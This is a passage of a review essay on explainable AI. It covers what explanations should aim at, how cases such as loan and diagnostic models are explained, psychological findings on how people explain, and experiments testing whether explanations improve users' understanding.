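# What explanations of AI systems should aim at: comprehensibility, trust, adoption or safety

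## What is an explanation of an AI system, and what is it meant to achieve?

An explanation of an AI system is information a person receives about why or how the system produced an output, or why it behaves as it does. Banks, hospitals and courts use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or parole, and many of these systems work in ways that even their developers cannot follow. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for producing explanations and studies how they affect the people who receive them.

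People want explanations of AI systems for different reasons. Some want to understand the system (comprehensibility). Others want grounds for trusting it, or want other people to trust it (trust). A company that has built or bought a system wants staff and customers to use it (adoption). Engineers and regulators want to keep it from doing harm (safety). An explanation that serves one of these goals well may serve another badly.

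Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, and refuses everyone whose estimate is above 25%. An applicant who earns $2,800 a month asks for $20,000. The model returns 31%, and the bank turns her down.

### Why the model is opaque

If a programmer had written the bank's lending rules by hand, the bank could look up the rule that counted against her. In machine learning, instead of writing rules, developers give a training algorithm the records of past loans, with each borrower's income, debts and repayments. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit what happened. For this kind of data, the result is often a large collection of decision trees. The model passes the application through, say, 1,000 small trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests and returns a number, and these numbers add up to the score.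 The bank can print out every step, but no single line explains why this applicant scored 31%, because the score depends on all 1,000 trees, and income appears in them hundreds of times, each time combined with something else.

A learned model is hard to interpret partly because of its size. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that its structure also may not match the features a person would use to decide, so it would remain hard to interpret even if someone could inspect it. They give the example of image recognition, where noise too faint for a human to see can change the classification, because the model has learned to depend on features that people do not perceive.

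### Kinds of explanation

The bank could avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a six-row points table or a short list of if-then rules. The usual objection is that simple models predict less well. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, saw an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. However, they called the graph illustrating this tension "notional", meaning that it shows what they expected rather than measured data.

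More often the bank keeps its opaque model and adds a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Feature-importance methods divide the result among the inputs. The best known, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. If the average applicant's estimated risk is 15% and hers is 31%, there is a difference of 16 percentage points to divide, in this simplified example between just two inputs, income and existing debt. Knowing only her income would move the estimate from 15% to 23%, while knowing only her debt would move it to 17%. Knowing both gives 31%. Income therefore adds 8 points if it is considered first and 14 if it is considered second, and its Shapley value is the average, 11. Debt adds 2 or 8, which averages 5, and the two values sum to 16. With forty inputs there are too many orders to try, so much of the software estimates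 the values from a sample. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) uses a loan example to show that, as a result, two runs on the same application with different random seeds can yield different sets of "important" features.

Another way to get feature importance is to make many slightly altered copies of the application, record the model's output for each, and fit a simple formula to those outputs. The formula's weights serve as the explanation for applicants similar to this one. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision, such as telling the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of $3,000 a month. Example-based methods show her past applicants who resemble her and what happened to them.

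All of these can be local explanations, which concern one output. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance by showing which inputs matter most across all applicants. McDermid and colleagues observe that a person who wants to contest a refusal needs a local explanation after the decision, whereas someone judging a system before its release needs a global one.

The bank might also have a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, decide on the application and explain its decision. The model would answer in fluent prose, and it might write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. All of this text is output from the same opaque model, and nothing in how the model writes it guarantees that it matches the computation that led to the refusal, even though it reads like a human loan officer's account.

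Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, and an explanation can have one without the other. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, discusses a photograph that a classifier labels "beagle" and an explaining algorithm that cuts out the part of the picture responsible for the label. A human viewer might think the cut-out would be better if it included the dog's legs, but that depends on whether the classifier used them, and Weller warns against judging such an explanation by what people find relevant in the image. In the loan case, Martens and colleagues imagine an explanation that cites "employment stability", which an applicant would find believable even though the model never uses it.

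Even a faithful explanation can only tell an applicant why the system denied her credit, not why she is not creditworthy. Martens and colleagues stress this distinction, since a model may predict well from inputs that are only correlated with the real causes of default. The explanation also does not justify the decision. It can show that income carried a large weight, but whether income should carry that weight is a question for the people who chose the data and trained the model, and McDermid and colleagues would refer the applicant to them.

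### Four goals and how to measure them

Comprehensibility is the degree to which a given person understands a system well enough to predict or question its behaviour. It depends on the person as well as the system. A points table that a loan officer reads at a glance may baffle an applicant. The most direct measure is a prediction test, in which researchers show people new cases and count how often they correctly predict the output. Weller suggests two harder tests, inspired by remarks attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman. The first is whether the person could rebuild the system with expert help. In the second, she explains the system to a newcomer, who then takes the prediction test in her place.

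Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can count on this system". Reliance is behaviour, acting on the system's output, and it can exist without trust. A loan officer whose manager forbids her to overrule a model relies on it even if she thinks it is worthless. Trustworthiness has formal definitions, but in plain terms it is the property of a system that makes trust in it warranted, whether or not anyone trusts it.

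A high trust rating is ambiguous because people's attitude to a system, their behaviour towards it and its merit can diverge. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) write in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* that people who trust a system too little keep supervising it and stepping in, which wastes its benefits, while people who trust it too much stop questioning it. A bank should want appropriate reliance from its staff, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance. To measure either, researchers need cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong.

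Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a system and keep using it. Purchases and usage logs measure it directly. In many studies, researchers instead ask people whether they would use the system, which is easier but provides weaker evidence.

Safety means an acceptably low risk of harm from a system in a stated use. It is measured by rates of harm and error, which a questionnaire about the explanation cannot provide. For a car, these are the rates of crashes and injuries. For the bank, they include how often it refuses loans to people who would have repaid them and how often it gives people loans they cannot afford.

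### One refusal, four explanations

If the aim is the applicant's understanding, the bank might write to her as follows:

> The model estimated your risk of not repaying at 31%, and we refuse loans above 25%. Your income of $2,800 a month was the main reason, and your existing debts counted for about half as much. Nothing else in your application made a noticeable difference. If you earned $3,000 and all else stayed the same, you would have got the loan.

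She can now work out what a raise of $200 would do, and if the bank has her income wrong she can object. A letter meant to secure her acceptance of the refusal, and her goodwill as a customer, would look different:

> Thank you for applying. We judge every application by the same criteria, and your income does not currently support a loan of this size. You are welcome to apply again, and our staff will gladly talk through your options.

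Every sentence in it may be true, and she may well come away better disposed towards the bank than after the first letter, with its blunt percentages. But she could not predict the model's next decision from it. The manager who is considering whether to buy the model has no interest in this applicant and needs a global account:

> The model gives most weight to income, debts and repayment history, as your loan officers do. On last year's applications, it would have cut losses from bad loans by 12%. For each refusal, it prints a reason that your staff can read out to the customer.

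A safety auditor would want to know where the model fails:

> Among past borrowers who repaid in full, the model would have refused 9% of the men and 14% of the women. Changing only the postcode reverses the decision in 6% of cases. The printed reasons matched the model's behaviour in 88% of our tests, and most of the mismatches involved self-employed applicants. We have not tested the model on applicants under 21.

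The texts differ in what they disclose and whose interests they serve, as well as in length and technical level. The auditor's findings could prevent the sale to the manager. The applicant's letter discloses an income threshold that the bank may regard as a trade secret, and Martens and colleagues list this risk among the ways an explanation can go wrong. They also describe a bank that tells an applicant she needed a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan, but withholds another counterfactual that is equally true of the model, that she would have got the loan if she had been a man. The explanation she receives is faithful to the model but incomplete. It helps the bank keep her calm and hides the fact that an auditor would look for.

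### Three lists of purposes

Weller gives eight types and goals of transparency, Martens and colleagues name five purposes, and Langer and colleagues drew 29 "desiderata" from a review of more than 100 publications. Sorted roughly by the four goals, the main entries fall out like this:

| Goal | Weller | Langer and colleagues | Martens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Developers understand how the system works; users can predict it or understand one decision | Education, science | Long-term learning by everyone involved |
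| Trust | Users gain a sense of trust; society becomes comfortable with the system | Trust, confidence, trustworthiness | Justifying single decisions; trust as a step towards adoption |
| Adoption | Users keep using the system, or take an action such as a purchase | Acceptance, satisfaction | Acceptance and likelihood of adoption |
| Safety | Expert audit; monitoring and testing for safety standards | Safety, robustness, verification | Revealing faulty reasoning; improving models |

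Unlike the other two lists, Weller's distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. When an explanation helps a user check a decision, the user is both. When a company explains a decision so that the user will feel comfortable and stay, or explains a recommendation so that she will click through and buy, she is the audience and the company benefits. Weller is suspicious of these two types of explanation, but thinks the other six are broadly good for society if the explanations are faithful. He also regards transparency as a means to other goals in some settings. With self-driving cars, he argues, the main concern is reliable safety, and engineers might do more good by working on safety directly than by pursuing full transparency.

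Langer and colleagues list trust, trustworthiness, acceptance and safety separately and assign them to different groups. For example, they assign trustworthiness to regulators, and safety to users and the organisations that deploy a system. Where the literature named nobody, they say they made the assignment themselves, mostly by common sense. Their table is more useful as a record of the evidence in 2021. It links 78 publications to trust, but 67 of them did not test the claim empirically. Of the rest, two found supporting evidence, three found mixed results and six were inconclusive. For safety, the table lists seven publications and no empirical results.

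Martens and colleagues put acceptance and adoption first on their list, and they include trust in that entry as the means by which explanations lead to adoption. On their scheme, a bank that wants customers to trust its model wants that trust for the sake of adoption. Treating trust as a means to adoption is much older than their paper.

### The chain from explanation to adoption

MYCIN was a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of hand-written if-then rules. According to the team's retrospective chapter, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, its explanations began when Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, added a debugging command that displayed the rule in use as program code. The team then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a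 physician. Scott, Clancey and colleagues show the later version at work in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program answered that it was trying to determine the category of the organism, listed three facts it had already established, and printed the rule that would apply if the infection came from outside the hospital. Typing HOW showed where a fact had come from, in one case the physician's own earlier answer. These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because MYCIN displayed the same rules that it ran.

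Scott and colleagues begin by claiming that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. The retrospective argues that if potential users and managers understand how the system reaches its conclusions on several test cases, and find the process reasonable, they will be more likely to trust it on new ones. The team also reports a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable system. The survey recorded what doctors said they would require, which is not the same as what they would use. Safety is not named among the chapter's five reasons for explanation, which are understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion.

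As programs began to learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, people wanted explanations of what the programs had learned. Ryszard Michalski, who published the chapter *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* in 1983, proposed a "comprehensibility postulate" in the same decade. Martens and colleagues summarise it as the requirement that people should be able to interpret the results of machine learning in natural language. The most accurate models of the following decades did not meet this requirement.

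In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, issued a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The goal was to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. The project page for XAITK, the software toolkit that grew out of it, gives the goal without the word "appropriately". This matters because an explanation that lowers a user's trust in a bad model meets DARPA's original goal but would seem to fail under XAITK's version.

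Gunning and Aha write that the programme would measure success by comparing people who worked with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and a control group that used a conventional system. Evaluators would record satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust. This plan was based on a model in which an explanation informs the user's mental model of the system (her working picture of how it behaves), which then affects her performance and leads to trust that may be appropriate or inappropriate. Langer and colleagues likewise hold that explanatory information serves every other goal through understanding.

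Together, these works contain a chain of assumptions: explanation leads to understanding, understanding to trust, and trust to adoption. Each is an empirical claim, and the following sections test them in turn. None is obviously true in the bank's case. The applicant may fully understand the first letter and trust the model less because she now knows that $200 a month decided the outcome. The manager may distrust the model and buy it anyway because it is cheaper than loan officers. All three assumptions can also hold for a model that wrongly refuses one creditworthy woman in seven, and a good explanation would then spread the harm by helping to get the model adopted.

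## What do psychology and social science say an explanation should do?

Computer scientists who build explainable AI have mostly relied on their own sense of what makes an explanation good. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) reviewed the reading list of a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 papers that were actually about explainable AI, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research. Four tested their explanations on people. The sample is small, and the paper calls it only illustrative. It argues that AI researchers design explanations for themselves, although the people who know a model best are poor judges of what a patient or a job applicant will find useful.

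Tim Miller, a computer scientist and the first of the three, also wrote a long survey of the research they had found missing. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller concentrated on everyday explanations, which concern why a particular thing happened, and picked out four findings that he believed most AI researchers did not know.

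### Four findings about how people explain

People tend to ask why something happened when they had expected something else. Their question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what they expected (the foil), though they often leave Q unsaid. *Explanation and Abductive Inference* (Lombrozo, 2012) illustrates this with the bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

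Suppose a company's hiring system scores CVs, and the company invites everyone with at least 70 points to an interview. Amina scores 64 and gets no invitation. She could have several contrasts in mind:

| Her question | An answer that fits it |
|---|---|
| Why did you turn me down rather than invite me? | You have managed people for six months. With two years, you would have scored 75. |
| Why did you turn me down when you invited Ben, who has the same degree and the same job? | Ben has a safety certificate, which is worth 8 points. |
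| Why did you turn me down this year when you invited me last year? | You scored 64 both times. We raised the pass mark from 60 to 70. |

All three answers are true of the same rejection, but the answer about the pass mark doesn't help someone who wants to know why Ben did better. Most of the researchers Miller reviews think that every why-question has a foil, but he notes that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They hold that people sometimes ask out of curiosity, with no foil in mind, and then want a full causal explanation.

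Contrast makes the explainer's job easier because facts that fit both possibilities can be left out. Suppose a diagnostic system labels a patient's illness as pneumonia when the doctor expected bronchitis. The system can point to a cloudy patch on the chest X-ray and leave out the cough and fever, which fit both illnesses. But the software has to find out what the foil is. A second doctor, who had expected heart failure, would learn less from the patch, since fluid from a failing heart can look similar. People are good at guessing the foil from wording and tone, but Miller and colleagues concede that a machine may have difficulty getting it from its user. Many methods fix the foil in advance. The Shapley values in the loan example explained why the figure was 31% rather than the average of 15%, while the applicant presumably wanted to know why it was not below the limit of 25%.

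People also keep explanations short by selecting one or two causes and leaving the listener to fill in the rest. The causes of any event go back indefinitely. In Lombrozo's example, the full story of why Carl ordered carrot cake instead of chocolate cake might begin with the origins of the universe, but it is enough to say that carrot cake is his favourite. According to Miller and colleagues, people favour causes close to the event, and trace the causal chain further back if it leads to a human action or something abnormal. If Amina's score depends on forty inputs, a recruiter might mention her year out of work because it is unusual and omit her choice of degree, even if the degree lowered her score more.

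Miller's third finding is that people prefer causes to probabilities. He says truth and likelihood still matter, but a statistical generalisation does not satisfy people as an explanation unless it comes with a cause. "Of patients with readings like these, 83% had pneumonia" is a poor answer to the doctor's question. A colleague would tell her, "Infection has filled part of the lung with fluid, and the fluid shows up as a cloudy patch." However, a classifier trained on X-rays and diagnoses may have learned only that certain patterns go with certain labels. If its designers make it print the colleague's explanation, they have supplied the cause themselves. That explanation would satisfy the doctor and is medically sound, but it may not be faithful to how the model arrived at its output.

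The last finding is that explanations are social, so what a person says when explaining something depends on what she thinks the listener already knows. Miller and colleagues draw on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who treats explanation as conversation and applies the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation to it. Under these rules, speakers should say only what they believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. A radiologist who asks why the system chose pneumonia rather than a tumour can take the answer in technical terms. The patient needs plainer words and will probably need to ask a follow-up question. Users could ask follow-up questions in a limited way with MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands, but they can't with a printed list of feature weights.

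### What people use explanations for

Lombrozo sees learning as the main function of explanation. She cites the social psychologist Fritz Heider, who suggested in 1958 that people explain events to relate them to more general processes, which gives them a stable picture of their surroundings and some possibility of control. For example, a patient who learns why a drug made her ill can predict which other drugs will do the same and avoid them. The view that explanation serves learning fits the evidence that people mostly ask about what surprises them. Lombrozo notes, however, that surprise is hard to define. It can't just mean improbability, because every sequence of twenty coin flips is extremely improbable and most don't lead anyone to ask for an explanation.

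People also explain things to persuade others and to assign blame. Miller cites the psychologist Bertram Malle's view that people explain partly to manage social interactions, by changing what others believe, feel or do. A hospital that explains why an operation went wrong may be teaching its surgeons or settling who is at fault. Prediction and control fit the goal of comprehensibility, while persuasion fits the goals of trust and adoption. Psychology therefore offers no single standard for a good explanation, because one that persuades has served an ordinary purpose of explanation even if the listener has learned nothing.

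Useful learning can also be shallow. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) says that laypeople's explanatory understanding is remarkably coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and that most people overestimate it. He adds that scientists may not be so different. He thinks science succeeds because scientists learn to use what others understand.

### The preference for simple and broad explanations

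When several explanations fit the facts, people tend to prefer the one that cites fewer causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, gave 48 students a questionnaire about diseases on an alien planet, so that nobody could use real medical knowledge. In one version, an alien had sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, a second caused only the soreness, and a third caused only the spots. Asked to choose the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students who read this version chose the first disease alone over the combination of the other two. In another version, either of two diseases could cause both symptoms, but one affected about 73 of the planet's 750 aliens and the other about 50. Of the students who read that version, 92% chose the more common disease.

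The first result may partly reflect judgments about probability rather than just a taste for neatness. When Lombrozo asked the students to justify their choices, 39% of those who chose the single disease said that it was more likely to be true. This is often good reasoning. If two independent diseases each affect one person in a hundred, only one in ten thousand has both. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) describe the possibility that people use simplicity as a cue to probability because they assume diseases are rare.

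The cue fails when the separate causes are common. Suppose one person in five has a cold, one in five has a rash from a new soap, and the two are unrelated. One person in 25 then has both, whereas a rare disease that causes cough and rash together may affect one in a thousand. The two-cause explanation is 40 times as likely as the single disease. In Lombrozo's later experiments, people were told how common the diseases were, but they preferred two diseases to one only when the two-disease explanation was about four times as probable. Those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation afterwards also overestimated how common its cause was. People gave up their preference for simplicity when the probabilities left no doubt about which explanation was more likely.

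Later work suggests that the preference for simple explanations depends on the case. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the preference strongest in cases like Treda's, where either one cause or two could explain two separate effects. The preference was modest when either one cause or two acting together could explain a single effect, and it reversed in another causal arrangement. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, point out that a simpler explanation often accounts for the data less well, so preferring a more complex one can also be reasonable.

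People also like explanations to be broad, covering many cases with one principle. Lombrozo reviews experiments in which people learned to sort objects into categories. Those who explained why each object belonged to its category were more likely to discover a subtle rule covering all the objects than those who described them, thought aloud or studied as they pleased. But explaining made learning worse when the material had no such rule. This matters for AI because a model that adds up the outputs of a thousand small decision trees may not follow a broad rule either, and people trying to explain it will tend to look for one.

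### The value of doing the explaining

In those experiments the learners produced explanations themselves, whereas most explainable AI gives people finished ones. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2015), in *Inference to the Best Explanation (IBE) Versus Explaining for the Best Inference*, argue that the act of explaining can be worth more than the explanation it produces. Their main evidence comes from a study by Caren Walker and colleagues of young children, who tend to judge objects by appearance until sometime between the ages of three and six. Each child saw three blocks. The first activated a toy, the second looked the same but did not activate it, and the third looked different but did activate it. The experimenters then revealed a hidden part inside the first block and asked which of the others was likely to contain the same part. The better answer is the third block, because it also activated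 the toy.

Before this question, the experimenters had asked some of the children to explain why each block did or did not work. Those children gave the better answer more often, even when their explanations were inaccurate. Children who mostly explained the effect by the block's appearance chose the third block 53% of the time, compared with 63% for those who mostly appealed to the kind of block, 45% for those who gave other explanations, and 40% for those who were not asked to explain. The difference between the last two groups is small. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo suggest that trying to explain draws attention to what matters causally, prompts comparison between cases and reveals gaps in one's knowledge. They also concede that false explanations may rarely do more good than harm.

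Other findings in Lombrozo's review support the same conclusion. Tutors often learn more than the pupils they explain things to, and students who explain a worked example to themselves usually do better on later tests than students who only study it, especially on problems that go beyond the material. Teachers' explanations often don't help unless they fit what the learner already knows. A doctor who reads a finished account of a diagnosis may therefore miss much of the benefit of working it out herself. Miller has since proposed that a system should give people evidence for and against several options, which leaves more of the explaining to them.

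### Why the feeling of understanding is poor evidence

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and can openers. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the way 48 items work. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

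The participants overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. A person who tries to name a capital finds out at once whether she can. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that with a device such as a zip, she may mistake knowing how to use it for knowing how it works. Experience with a decision aid could produce the same confusion. A doctor who has used a diagnostic system for a year knows where to click and what the colours mean, and she may feel that she also knows how it reaches a diagnosis.

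Writing an explanation exposed the illusion of understanding, but receiving one can strengthen it. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them. An explanation can also make something seem less strange without making people better at predicting it. Lombrozo reports a study in which both students and clinicians found a person's symptoms more "normal" once they could explain them.

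People may even respond to something that only has the form of a reason. In an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published in 1978, an experimenter asked people at a university photocopier to let her go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when she added "because I'm in a rush", and 93% agreed when she added "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. When she had more pages to copy than the person she was interrupting, 24% agreed whether she gave the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when she gave the real one. Langer measured compliance, not understanding, so her result bears more directly on acceptance than on comprehension. It suggests that people check a reason more closely when more is at stake for them. Later researchers pursued this possibility by giving users of AI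 systems empty explanations.

People treat the sense of understanding that an explanation gives them as a sign that it is correct. In 2002, the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that this sense comes partly from overconfidence and from hindsight, which makes an outcome look inevitable once we know it. On his view, the feeling is a valid cue only if the explanation is accurate, which the feeling cannot establish. Asking people whether an AI system's explanation helped them understand is therefore a weak test of whether it did. A prediction test avoids this problem because it does not depend on the feeling.

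### From how people explain to how machines should explain

Most of these findings describe what people do. Miller argues that designers should build on them, mainly because AI researchers' intuitions are an unreliable guide to what other people need, and because people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. These are good reasons to study human explanation, but they do not show that a machine should copy all of it.

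An explanation designed to please people would be short, cite one or two causes, favour unusual ones and tell a causal story, but it could still badly misrepresent the model. Explaining a patient's symptoms by one disease rather than two makes sense because diseases are usually rare. There is no similar reason to expect a single cause for a learned model's output, since a trained model will use as many inputs as improve the fit unless developers force it to be simple. So the preference for simple explanations is a bias that a designer can exploit, intentionally or not.

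Miller writes that if an explanation is meant to generate trust, persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better "if we want them to act in some positive way". He acknowledges that the explainer then has a different goal from the listener, who wants to understand. *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022), which also takes its design advice from cognitive psychology, lists persuasion among the purposes a designer may choose. Its example of a well-defined purpose is to "convince conservative user X to start exercising more". That may do little harm, but a hospital that used persuasive explanations to make doctors follow a diagnostic system would increase their reliance on it whether or not the system was right.

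One reply is that designers can use research on contrast and conversation to work out what a person is asking, while the truth of an answer depends only on the model. A system can work out that the doctor's foil is bronchitis and still report only what made the difference to its output. It also need not choose which causes to mention the way people do. Software can measure how much each input affected Amina's score and mention her degree, which lowered it the most, before her year out of work, which is more striking.

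The preference for causes is harder to accommodate, because listeners confuse the cause of the output with the cause of the illness. A system can faithfully report that blanking out the cloudy patch changes the model's output from pneumonia to bronchitis, which is a causal fact about the model. The claim that infection produced the patch is a separate one. A faithful explanation would have to keep the two apart, and many people will find it less satisfying for that reason.

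Defenders of Miller's approach can also point out that information helps correct biases, since Lombrozo's participants accepted complex explanations once the probabilities were unambiguous. But this correction relies on statistical information, which people find unsatisfying by itself, according to Miller's third finding. Designers may therefore have to choose between an explanation that people like and one that corrects their biases.

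Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, agree that explanations should be contrastive, selective and social, but they want these features so that people can discuss and contest decisions. They worry about the simplified models that much of explainable AI offers as explanations. They compare these models to Newtonian physics, which is useful to an engineer who knows where it breaks down. A lay user usually does not know a simplified model's limits, and they adapt an example of Miller's to show how the model can mislead. Someone who believes a creature is a bee, because it has six legs and four wings, will not change his mind on hearing that it has three wings, because he will assume it lost one. If he hears that it has two, he may decide it is a fly. A single weight for "number of wings" cannot represent this, yet many feature-importance methods report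 a single weight. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that a simplified model is a reliable explanation only if its recipients understand its limits.

Every explanation leaves something out, so omission alone doesn't make a simplified explanation deceptive. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, makes this point about science and recommends that researchers treat every explanation as provisional and look for ways to prove it wrong. The doctor can do the same if the system's explanation is specific enough. If it identifies the cloudy patch as what determined the system's output, she can blank out the patch, predict the new output, and check her prediction.

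## Do explanations help people understand AI systems?

The doctor who blanks out the cloudy patch and checks her prediction is testing herself the way researchers test users of AI systems. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field should define understanding in terms of human abilities, so that someone understands a system to the extent that she can do certain things with what she knows about it.

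### How to test understanding

Besides asking a loan officer to predict the output of the bank's loan model for a new application, researchers can give her a what-if test, which asks what the model would return if the applicant with the 31% estimate paid off half their debts. In an error test, researchers give her an application that the model handles badly, perhaps because someone typed an income of $280 instead of $2,800, and see whether she overrides the result.

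Spotting an error takes more than knowledge of the model. The officer might know exactly how the model turns $280 into a high risk and still not notice that the figure must be a typing mistake. People can also score well at predicting the model's decisions without understanding it. If the bank refuses 80% of applicants, someone who always guesses "refused" will be right 80% of the time, so researchers have to compare people who saw explanations with people who saw only the outputs.

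Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to predict the outputs of models that researchers usually consider easy to follow, and to answer what-if questions about them. People's answers were less accurate when an output took more operations to work out by hand. A decision tree that is easy to follow with five branches may therefore be impossible to follow with fifty.

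### The apartment experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some people saw the weights, which included $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw a black box that showed only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and the two models' predictions matched for all but one apartment. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

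In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. For each of the next twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The gap between their guess and the prediction measured how well they could predict the model, and the gap between their estimate and the prediction measured how closely they followed it. The last two apartments were unusual because each had only one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model priced both too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

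People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. In this sense, showing people how a model works helped them understand it, provided the model was small. People who saw all eight weights were worst at predicting the model's output, worse than people who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than those with the eight-feature black box, although they would have done better by copying its predictions. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The later experiments were designed to find out why.

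| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Effect of visible weights on correcting the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | (original design) | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower, closer to the US median | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | None found |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's output; half the people saw a warning about odd layouts | Harmful without the warning, none found with it |

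Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the strange layout because the weights gave them too much to take in. People who had predicted the model's output well may also have anchored on the inflated figure they had just written down. In the fourth experiment, people wrote down no such figure, and the weights still did harm unless a message in red told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This supports the overload explanation, although the researchers did not measure what people paid attention to.

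These findings concern laypeople using one simple model for one task, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms at once. Seeing the weights did help the researchers, who noticed how much each bathroom added to the model's price and designed the odd apartments to exploit it. That would have been harder with a black box. Transparency therefore helped people looking for faults in advance, even though it hindered participants pricing apartments.

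### Counterfactuals with ranges

The apartment experiments showed people the model itself, whereas *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of post-hoc explanation on 236 people. The AI was a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and it valued Dutch houses from ten features. One group saw no explanations, a second saw SHAP scores, and a third saw ordinary counterfactuals, for example that the AI would have valued a house €50,000 lower if the house had 95 square metres of living space. The fourth group saw interval counterfactuals, which give ranges, such as 90 to 100 square metres.

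There is a philosophical reason to expect ranges to help. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, draws on the philosopher James Woodward's view that explanations show what would happen if things were different. On this view, a good explanation answers many what-if questions, whereas an ordinary counterfactual describes a single case.

In the first part of the experiment, people estimated the true price of 20 houses with the AI's valuation on the screen. The interval group came closer to the true prices than the group without explanations, and Röber and colleagues count this as better understanding. However, people can also get closer to the true price by relying on the AI's number without understanding anything about it. The second part tested understanding more directly by showing people only the features of 20 new houses and asking them to guess the AI's valuation. No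 group did significantly better than any other, though with about 59 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Röber and colleagues call interval explanations clearly superior to the other kinds, but they found no statistically significant differences between the three kinds of explanation.

In the third part, people decided for each of 30 houses whether they or the AI should estimate the price, and smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a gift card. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations. But for half the houses, the researchers hid three of the ten features, and there all four groups chose the AI at similar rates, more than half the time. Röber and colleagues infer that the effect of an explanation depends on how much information people have, though their experiment does not show why. One likely reason is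 that people who can see only part of a house's description have grounds to leave the estimate to the AI, whatever they have learned about how it works.

### When people rate their own understanding

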